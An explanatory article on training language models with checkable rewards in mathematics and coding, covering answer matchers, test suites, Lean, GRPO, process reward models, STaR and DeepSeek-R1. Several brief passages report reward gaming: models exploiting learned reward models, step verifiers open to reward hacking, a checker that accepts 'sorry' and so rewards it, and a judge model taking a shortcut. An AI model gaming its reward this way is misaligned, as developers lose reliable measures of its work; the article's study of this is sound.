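# Training language models with verifiers on mathematics and coding problems

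## Problems with checkable answers and how a verdict trains a model

Training with verifiers is a family of methods for improving a language model on problems whose answers a program or a second model can check. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to continue ordinary text, which makes it fluent but not reliably correct. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check whether an answer is correct, and it can do so millions of times without a human reader. Developers can then train the model on those verdicts. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the method used to train models from human feedback, but replaces the reward model, a network trained to predict which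 of two answers people prefer, with a function that checks each answer.

Papers in this field use "verifier" for two things. One is a checker, an ordinary program that decides whether an answer is right. The other is a trained verifier, a language model that has learned to judge solutions and can misjudge them.

### Three problems and their checkers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems written by people. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 96 / 16 = 6. A model writes out its working and ends with a number. The checker is an answer matcher, which extracts the final number from the model's text, compares it with the stored answer and returns "right" or "wrong". *Tulu 3* gave a reward of 10 for "right" and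 0 for "wrong".

The matcher checks only the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out earns full credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines separate marks for the reasoning and the answer, then sets the reward equal to the answer's mark. The matcher can also reject a correct answer if the stored one is wrong. In another GSM8K problem, six guests start with 36 sodas; three drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which leaves 14. The worked solution adds a stray 3 and arrives at 11, so a matcher would mark 14 wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors that break them.

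Answers to harder mathematics problems can be hard to check because the same quantity can be written as a fraction, a root or a decimal. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoided this by having a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

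The usual checker for programming problems is a test suite. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python tasks. One task supplies the header of a function called incr_list, a description (return the list with each element increased by 1) and an example in which [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. The checker runs the model's code on a set of inputs and passes it only if every output is correct. Comparing the code with a reference solution would work badly, because many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. They ran all the code in a sandbox, cut off from the host machine and the network, because they couldn't know in advance what model-written code would do. HumanEval has an average of 7.7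 tests per task, so a pass is good evidence that a program works, but not proof.

Lean is a programming language in which people state theorems and write proofs that a machine can check. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which the task is to prove that b = a for natural numbers a and b, given the hypothesis that a = b. The model writes tactics, which are commands that transform the current goal until nothing remains to prove. Here, a single tactic that applies the symmetry of equality to the hypothesis is enough. Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof, and a small trusted core, the kernel, checks that proof against the rules of the logic. Lean then either accepts the proof or returns an error message. For instance, if a user tries to prove 1 ≠ 1 by direct computation, Lean reports that the proposition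 is false.

Unlike an answer matcher, Lean needs only the statement and the proof, not a stored answer, so it can check a proof of something nobody has proved before. But a file can use the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or declare extra axioms, so the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends listing the axioms behind a result. To guard against deliberately misleading proofs, among which it counts unreviewed AI output, it also recommends a tool that rebuilds the proof in a sandbox and confirms that the theorem proved is the one requested. *Aristotle* (2025), a theorem-proving system, writes each proof it finds into a self-contained file, runs Lean on it and checks which axioms the proof uses. These precautions matter more in training than in ordinary use. A training step typically samples thousands of candidate proofs, according to *AXLE* (2026), which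 describes a cloud service for checking them, and a checker that accepted "sorry" would teach the model to write it. None of these checks can establish whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is right, while process rewards are given for individual steps of a solution. Answer matchers and test suites supply only outcome rewards. For solutions in ordinary prose, process rewards usually have to come from a trained model that scores each step, as in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

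In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) use Lean to give each proof a reward of 1 or 0 and to mark every tactic, or proof step. If the third of five tactics in a failed proof contains an error, the first two get one mark and the last three get another, because everything after the error builds on an invalid step. Training with both kinds of reward raised a 7-billion-parameter prover's score from 56.7 to 59.2 percent on miniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, with 64 attempts per problem. Its score on ProofNet, a second benchmark, stayed at about 19 percent. Kim and Yun report that the tactic marks beat outcome rewards alone in most settings, though the gains are modest.

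### Keeping the solutions that pass

The simplest use of a verdict is as a filter. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the checker marks them, and the developers fine-tune the model, or train it further, on only the solutions that pass. This method, called rejection sampling, needs no reinforcement learning and is still a common way to train models on mathematics. Its weakness is that the wrong solutions, often most of what the model wrote, go unused. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) put selected wrong attempts, followed by a prompt to reflect, before correct ones in the training text. This did better than plain filtering on several mathematics benchmarks.

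Repeating the cycle is called expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) presented it for the board game Hex. A slow search finds good moves, a network learns to imitate them, and the trained network then improves the next search. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats rejection sampling as expert iteration with a single round.

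Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, applied the idea to Lean. In each round, their model searched for proofs of about 25,000 statements from Lean's mathematical library. The researchers added the successful proofs to a deduplicated collection, fine-tuned the same base model afresh on the whole collection, and used the result for the next round. The share of held-out library theorems that the model proved in a single attempt rose from 56.3 to 62.6 percent. Using the same computing power for more searching, without retraining, did much worse. The scores of this 774-million-parameter model are long out of date, but a second finding has held up better. Given statements of sufficiently varied difficulty, without proofs, the model solved the easy ones first and worked its way up to harder ones over successive rounds.

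### The verdict as a reward

Reinforcement learning uses the verdict to adjust the probability of each answer the model samples. The basic rule is the policy gradient, "policy" being the field's word for the model under training. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) writes it for a checker in this form:

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is a problem, y is an answer sampled from the model, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and R is the verdict, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. J is the model's overall success rate, ∇ is the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over problems and sampled answers. Each right answer changes the parameters to make that answer more likely, while a wrong answer contributes nothing because R = 0. In this basic form, the rule therefore amounts to rejection sampling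 with fresh samples from the current model.

A baseline is a number, independent of the answer, that is subtracted from the reward R. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, and a well-chosen baseline makes the gradient less noisy. Wrong answers then have a negative weight, so training makes them less likely. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the baseline.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. The model answers the same problem several times, and the group's own average reward serves as the baseline:

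advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The two right answers together carry as much weight as the six wrong ones. Some software divides by seven instead of eight to compute the variance, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. With outcome rewards, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, including tokens in the sound steps of a solution that went wrong at the end. Most implementations also clip the update, which limits how far one training step can move a token's probability, and many add a penalty for drifting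 from a reference model.

*DeepSeekMath* compared these options on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Rejection sampling from the current model beat rejection sampling from the original one, mainly late in training, and GRPO beat both. The paper attributes GRPO's advantage to its ability to penalize wrong answers and to vary how strongly it reinforces or penalizes each answer. However, GRPO's rewards came from a trained reward model, while the rejection-sampling runs used plain correctness, so the comparison changed both the training method and the source of the reward. RLVR systems such as *DAPO* feed the checker's verdict directly into the GRPO formula.

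### Why difficulty matters

If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean of 1, so all the advantages are zero and the verdicts don't change the model. The same happens when all eight are wrong. In both cases, the compute used to generate eight full solutions produces no training signal.

How often a group's answers are all right or all wrong depends on the solve rate p, the share of the model's attempts at a problem that are correct. For a group of G answers, the probability is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, that is under 1 percent at a solve rate of one half and 66 percent at a solve rate of 5 percent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with a record of how often Meta's Llama-3.1-8B solved each in 64 attempts. They found that 44 percent of the problems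 would yield no signal with groups of eight, and 17 percent would still yield none with groups of 64. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes a shift during training from all-wrong groups, which are common while the model is weak, to all-right groups as it improves.

*DAPO* discards groups whose attempts all pass or all fail, and keeps sampling problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. Added as the last of five changes to plain GRPO, this step raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, from 42 to 50 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that with a fixed group size, the hardest problems are nearly always discarded, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Its method instead makes more attempts at hard problems.

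Mixed groups also differ in how much they move the model. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update on one problem is the group's standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between right and wrong answers. The standard deviation is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for the two-of-eight example and 0.331 when seven of eight are right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages in a 7–1 group. The lone wrong answer in such a group does get an advantage of −2.65, but the group as a whole still moves the model less than an even split does. The division narrows the gap between the even split and the 7–1 group from about 2.3 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. Dr. GRPO, a variant, leaves the division out. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the initially hardest quarter of problems reached a mean solve rate of 0.99 with the division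 and 0.88 without it, but the simulation replaced the language model with one adjustable probability per problem.

### Counting success over several attempts

Because models answer the same problem many times, papers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by sampling n attempts, counting the c correct ones and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

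where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. For the group with two right answers in eight, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@2 is 1 − 15/28 = 0.46, and pass@4 is 0.79. A benchmark score averages this over all the problems. The 2021 model Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval with one sample per task and 70.2 percent with 100.

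A high pass@100 is of little use without a checker to pick out the right attempt, but it helps researchers tell whether training has enabled a model to solve new problems. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved its 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy under majority voting, where the most frequent answer wins, but left pass@k unchanged. The training had made right answers more frequent on problems the model could already sometimes solve, but had not enabled it to solve new ones.

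### Two kinds of pair

The methods described so far need one model and a checker. Some systems add a second model to check answers that no program can check, such as proofs written in English. Others add one to supply more problems at the right difficulty. Polu and colleagues observed that self-play in games such as Go supplies a curriculum, since the opponent improves along with the player, whereas a theorem prover has a fixed list of statements to prove. They added extra statements, some generated automatically and some collected by hand. A second model can generate such problems instead.

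| Pair | Who acts | Who is trained | What each is rewarded for | Where the truth comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover and verifier | The prover writes a solution; the verifier judges it | The verifier, and in many systems the prover too | Prover: a solution the verifier accepts. Verifier: a judgement that matches the truth | Known answers or human grades for the training problems |
| Proposer and solver | The proposer sets a problem; the solver attempts it | Usually both, often as two roles of one model | Proposer: a valid problem of useful difficulty. Solver: a correct answer | A code executor or proof checker; in some systems, only the models' own judgements |

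Some papers call the proposer a conjecturer, challenger, setter or teacher. In theorem proving, "prover" usually means the solver.

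## Grade-school mathematics: the first trained verifiers and self-generated reasoning data

Cobbe and colleagues designed GSM8K to be easy for a bright middle-school student but hard for the language models of 2021. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the 7,500 training problems come with worked solutions in plain English. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's model family at the time, to imitate these solutions. Extrapolating across its sizes, they estimated that a model trained this way would need about 10^16 parameters to solve 80 percent of the test problems, while the largest GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10^11. One reason was that a model writing token by token couldn't go back and correct a mistake, so one early error could make the whole solution wrong. They therefore had the model write many solutions to each problem and trained a second model to pick one.

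### A verifier trained on final answers

The prover, which the paper calls the generator, first trained on the worked solutions for only two passes. More passes kept improving its single best answer, but its samples became more alike, and a set of 100 became less likely to contain a right one. The prover then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all, and an answer matcher labelled each one right or wrong by its final number, without checking the steps. The verifier, a language model with a small extra output for the score, learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right.

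The verifier estimates after every token whether the solution will be correct. In training, every token of a solution carries the same label, so the verifier has to make this prediction even from the opening lines. Verifiers learned this noisier task more slowly than scoring only finished solutions, but they ended up more accurate. Those that scored only finished solutions soon overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the extra predictions train a verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing the answers.

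At test time, the prover writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter prover and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Adding the verifier therefore improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. However, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes several times as much computation as writing one answer with the large model. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems.

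Accuracy rose as the prover wrote more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every right one. If one sample in a thousand is such a solution, the chance that the pool contains at least one is about 10 percent with 100 samples, 33 percent with 400 and 96 percent with 3,200. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a right solution, but that benefit ends once nearly every pool has one. Letting several top-scoring solutions vote on the answer raised accuracy. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

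GSM8K is no longer hard. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority vote over eight answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, solves 93.8 percent of the test problems without a verifier. Researchers moved on to choosing among samples on harder problems with verifiers that score each step, and to training models by reinforcement learning, with the matcher's results as the reward.

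### STaR: training on reasoning that reaches the right answer

Cobbe's prover started from thousands of solutions written by people. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did almost entirely without them. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with final answers, but only about ten worked examples. They used it to train GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, in a loop:

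1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. An answer matcher keeps the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers add the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct.
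4. The matcher keeps the retries that end in the right answer. The researchers leave the hint out of the training text, as if the model had found the reasoning unaided.
5. They fine-tune the original model on both sets of reasoning. The resulting model makes the next round of attempts, and the loop stops when accuracy levels off.

Without the retry, this method is close to the expert iteration that Polu and colleagues ran on Lean proofs, except that it uses an answer matcher instead of Lean. Zelikman and colleagues added the retry because a model in such a loop learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

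On CommonsenseQA, a five-way multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR brought GPT-J to 72.5 percent, or 68.8 percent without the retry. Fine-tuning GPT-J to answer directly gave 60.0 percent, and a GPT-3 model 30 times larger, also fine-tuned to answer directly, reached 73.0 percent. Scores on GSM8K were much lower. STaR reached 10.7 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for fine-tuning on direct answers and 3.1 percent for prompting an untuned model with worked examples. The retry made little difference on GSM8K, where it supplied reasoning for only 0.5 percent of the training problems. It helped far more with addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent in a single round.

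The low GSM8K score was due in large part to the base model. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind applied the same answer filter to a 70-billion-parameter model and chose each answer by a vote over 96 samples. This got 23.5 percent of the problems wrong, compared with 89.3 percent for GPT-J. Zelikman and colleagues found that they couldn't start the loop with the older GPT-2, even on addition.

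STaR relies on the assumption that reasoning which ends in a right answer is better than reasoning which doesn't, but a guess on a five-way multiple-choice question is right one time in five, whatever the reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled with more randomness to collect more training data, the models got worse. More attempts reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and on addition the written working became meaningless.

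According to *Generative Reward Models* (2024), several later methods adopted the loop. STaR is still the main iterative baseline in *EpiCaR* (2026), which notes that it often makes a model more accurate but less well calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less closely. Reinforcement learning has largely replaced STaR for training reasoning models, and DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example.

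### Right answers from wrong steps

Cobbe and colleagues knew that their matcher labelled some solutions correct that had reached the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. In one of their examples, the verifier gave such a solution a low score, which counts as an error because the solution was labelled correct.

To measure how often this happens, Uesato and colleagues had people read the steps. They report two error rates on GSM8K. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right answers whose solution contains at least one wrong step, estimated from 200 such solutions per model. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model multiplied correctly to find that he uses 12 masks in two days, but it also wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

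The experiment compared training on outcomes with training on steps. The most outcome-based version trained the model on its own solutions, filtered by final answer as in STaR, while the most step-based version trained it to imitate the human solutions in GSM8K. The researchers also trained two verifiers. The outcome verifier, like Cobbe's, learned from whether final answers were correct. The step verifier, which most papers call a process reward model, learned from 9,856 step labels. Annotators produced these labels by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

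| How the model learned | How the system chose among 96 samples | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, filtered by final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions, filtered by final answer | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
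| Own solutions, selected by an outcome verifier | Outcome verifier | 13.8% | 5.5% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same final-answer error, but the model trained on final answers had a much higher trace error, at 19.8 percent. Training on final answers also required much less labeling, with one to four tokens per problem compared with hundreds for a written solution. The trace errors are noisy because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure would fall to 7.9 percent if both raters had to find a mistake, and rise to 31.7 percent if one were enough.

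The low trace error in the last row of the table is surprising because that model never trained on human solutions or step labels and had only five worked examples in its prompt. Uesato and colleagues attribute the result to the outcome verifier, whose predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time but its own training labels only 77 percent of the time. They argue that a verifier can recognize a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

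### 800,000 step labels

A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) revisited the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, GPT-4, and a harder set of competition problems, MATH. People labelled the steps of each solution in order as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get the most from each label, the researchers mainly showed people solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current step verifier.

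When a solution is wrong, a step label gives more information than an outcome label. For example, one problem asked for the average score of a class in which 20 students scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The correct answer is 84. The model set up the sum correctly, then rewrote 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 as 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100 and got 83.33. A step label identifies the rewriting as the error, which an outcome label can't do. On hard problems most solutions contain an error, so another outcome label of "wrong" adds little.

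The step verifier's score for a solution is the product of its probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, so the rule slightly favours short solutions. Lightman and colleagues report that, when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the step verifier picked one with the right answer for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the outcome verifier and 69.6 percent for majority voting. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome verifier got slightly worse as the number of samples grew, much as Cobbe's verifier did, but the step verifier did not. These scores cover only final answers. Lightman and colleagues did not measure trace error or use either verifier to train the prover.

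The two verifiers had also been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller, controlled experiment. They used their large step verifier in place of human labellers and trained small verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label: a mark for each step up to the first mistake, a single verdict on whether every step was sound, and a check of the final answer. Step marks worked best at every training set size. The single verdict came second, clearly ahead of the answer check, because some solutions reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Final-answer labels therefore had two weaknesses: they counted some bad solutions as correct, and they didn't show where the mistake was in the others.

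The result appears to conflict with that of Uesato and colleagues, who found similar final-answer error with either kind of label. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels did better only as their number grew.

### Cheaper step labels, and judges trained without them

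Few groups could pay for 800,000 human judgements, and *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) identifies annotation cost as the bottleneck of the approach. Math-Shepherd labels a step automatically by having a model continue the solution from it many times and checking whether the continuations reach the right answer. Fan and colleagues object that a model can recover from a wrong step, so reaching the right answer doesn't show that the step was correct. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) instead uses a language model to translate the solution steps of a word problem into Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. Because Isabelle normally stops at the first error, the method runs it once per step, with the placeholder "sorry" in every other step. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026),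 automatic labels can still be less accurate than human ones, although it helps to keep only those on which several methods agree.

The stronger evidence against the need for step labels comes from models that learned to judge steps without them. ProcessBench asks a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or to declare every step correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained by reinforcement learning on problem solving, scored 83.5 and 83.7. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, and the same base model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 28.9. R1 and QwQ are much larger than that base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. But when Feng and colleagues trained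 a 7-billion-parameter model on final answers, its ability to judge steps improved along with its problem-solving accuracy, often sooner. Models still had trouble judging their own work. On difficult problems, fewer than 10 percent of the solutions they accepted were correct.

Fan and colleagues trained a judge deliberately in this way. It reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks every step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. GRPO rewards only the last prediction, so nothing checks the step marks. Training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. The idea is that a judge which really checks the steps will more often be right about the outcome. Fan and colleagues state the condition as an inequality:

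I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the judge's written reasoning Z carries about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model had already encoded (R) before it began to reason. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome D was before the reasoning began. The second term grows with the judge's error rate P_e, as long as that rate is below one half. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if every step label were known. So if the outcome is hard to predict beforehand, the judge usually predicts it correctly, and the step labels nearly determine it, the reasoning must contain information about the steps.

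The experiments support these conditions. A version of the judge that gave marks without writing out its reasoning gained only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the same base model with reasoning. Another base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its step marks got worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut. The gain was smaller in practical use than on ProcessBench. When choosing among eight solutions on five mathematics benchmarks, the trained judge reached 73.3 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for the same model before training and 67.8 percent for majority voting.

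On this evidence, hundreds of thousands of human step labels are no longer worth collecting to train a verifier for mathematics problems with known answers. Human step labels are still needed to test one, since ProcessBench requires the location of the first mistake. The conclusion about training does not extend to written proofs, which have no final answer to match. DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its proof verifier on grades for whole proofs.

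Whether to reward steps while training the prover itself is less settled. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable but sparse, while a trained step verifier gives more feedback but can be biased, which leaves room for reward hacking. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, avoided a trained verifier by comparing each calculation with GSM8K's worked solutions. Their 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 63.7 percent accuracy with step rewards alone and 53.8 percent with outcome rewards alone. Among 45 solutions examined for each model, the reasoning was valid in 10 with step rewards and 18 with outcome rewards, which contradicts the abstract's claim that step rewards led to more valid reasoning. The step-rewarded model wrote long solutions full of calculations that matched the worked solutions but often contradicted one another. A mix of 90 percent step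 reward and 10 percent outcome reward raised the number of valid solutions to 27, with 61.1 percent accuracy.

With outcome rewards alone, models still reach right answers through poor reasoning on hard problems. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), a language model graded the reasoning behind correct answers only. The grades were lower on problems that the model being trained had rarely solved at the start, and they stayed low throughout training on those it failed to learn.

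## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning trained from final answers alone

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released two reasoning models in January 2025. R1-Zero learned to reason from outcome rewards alone, with no worked solutions after its base training. R1 added rounds of fine-tuning to make the model more usable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both models. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), adds details of the training data and some failed attempts.

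### R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to continue text. It trained the model on reasoning problems whose answers a program could check: 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

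Each response could earn two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer passed an answer matcher or a test suite. The format reward went to responses that put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the result inside another. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had seen models exploit them during long training runs.

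DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 problems per step. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek puts the cost of the run at $202,000 in GPU rental, excluding the cost of the base model.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and majority voting raised it to 86.7 percent. The average human competitor scores 37.8 percent. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes 71.0 percent instead of 77.9 because it uses the figure from the first version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent.

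The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. The model increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. In one solution it broke off mid-equation with "Wait, wait", then went back over its steps. The count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold, but longer answers would raise that count even if the model checked itself no more often per page. Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, though it attributes the growth in length entirely to the model's own adaptation.

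Old test problems can leak into a model's training text. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but this filter can't catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after training. The finished R1 solved 75 percent of it, compared with 80 percent for OpenAI's o1.

The result also depended on the base model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores barely improved. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary fine-tuned version of that model. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it came out before o1, so its training text couldn't have included the output of reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text may have included such output, since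 the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's solutions to several thousand problems and kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on these examples before training it further with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek cautions in the supplement that R1's vivid first-person reasoning reflects this engineering and doesn't indicate human-like intelligence.

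The table gives scores at each stage. LiveCodeBench is a set of recent programming-contest problems, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare answers to general requests.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 50.0% | 24.7% |
| Base model fine-tuned on the rewritten solutions | 59.0% | 57.5% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 63.5% | 55.8% |
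| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 64.6% | 62.1% |
| R1, after a final round of reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 65.9% | 87.6% |

The model trained to imitate the rewritten solutions scored 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, and the next round of reinforcement learning recovered 15 of those points. The last round combined rewards for checked answers with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and its largest gains were on general requests. R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 to 78.8 percent) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8 to 71.5 percent). DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model but with ordinary fine-tuning, scored only 39.2 percent on AIME.

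On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8 percent using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent using 711 tokens. Voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. According to DeepSeek, voting helps less than long reasoning because separate answers can't build on one another, whereas a model writing one long solution can return to an earlier mistake.

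### Filtered solutions as data for smaller models

About 600,000 of the 800,000 fine-tuning examples are solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek produced them by rejection sampling from the model trained in the first round of reinforcement learning. For some problems, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 instead of a fixed rule to compare the answer with the stored one. DeepSeek also removed solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read. The mathematics solutions average about 6,100 tokens.

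Training a smaller model on a larger one's output is called distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the full set, without reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, the distilled Qwen models scored 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5 percent with 7 billion, 69.7 percent with 14 billion and 72.6 percent with 32 billion.

DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B directly, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model reached 47.0 percent on AIME and 40.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled model of the same size reached 72.6 and 57.2 percent. The filter is much like STaR's, but STaR's solutions came from the model under training, while the distillation solutions came from a model about 20 times larger. Distillation therefore takes little compute only if the larger model has already been trained.

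### The base model catches up at large k

*DeepSeek-R1* credits reinforcement learning with producing new reasoning strategies, but also concludes that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a trained model's ability was already present in its base model. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions using pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, at values of k in the hundreds or more.

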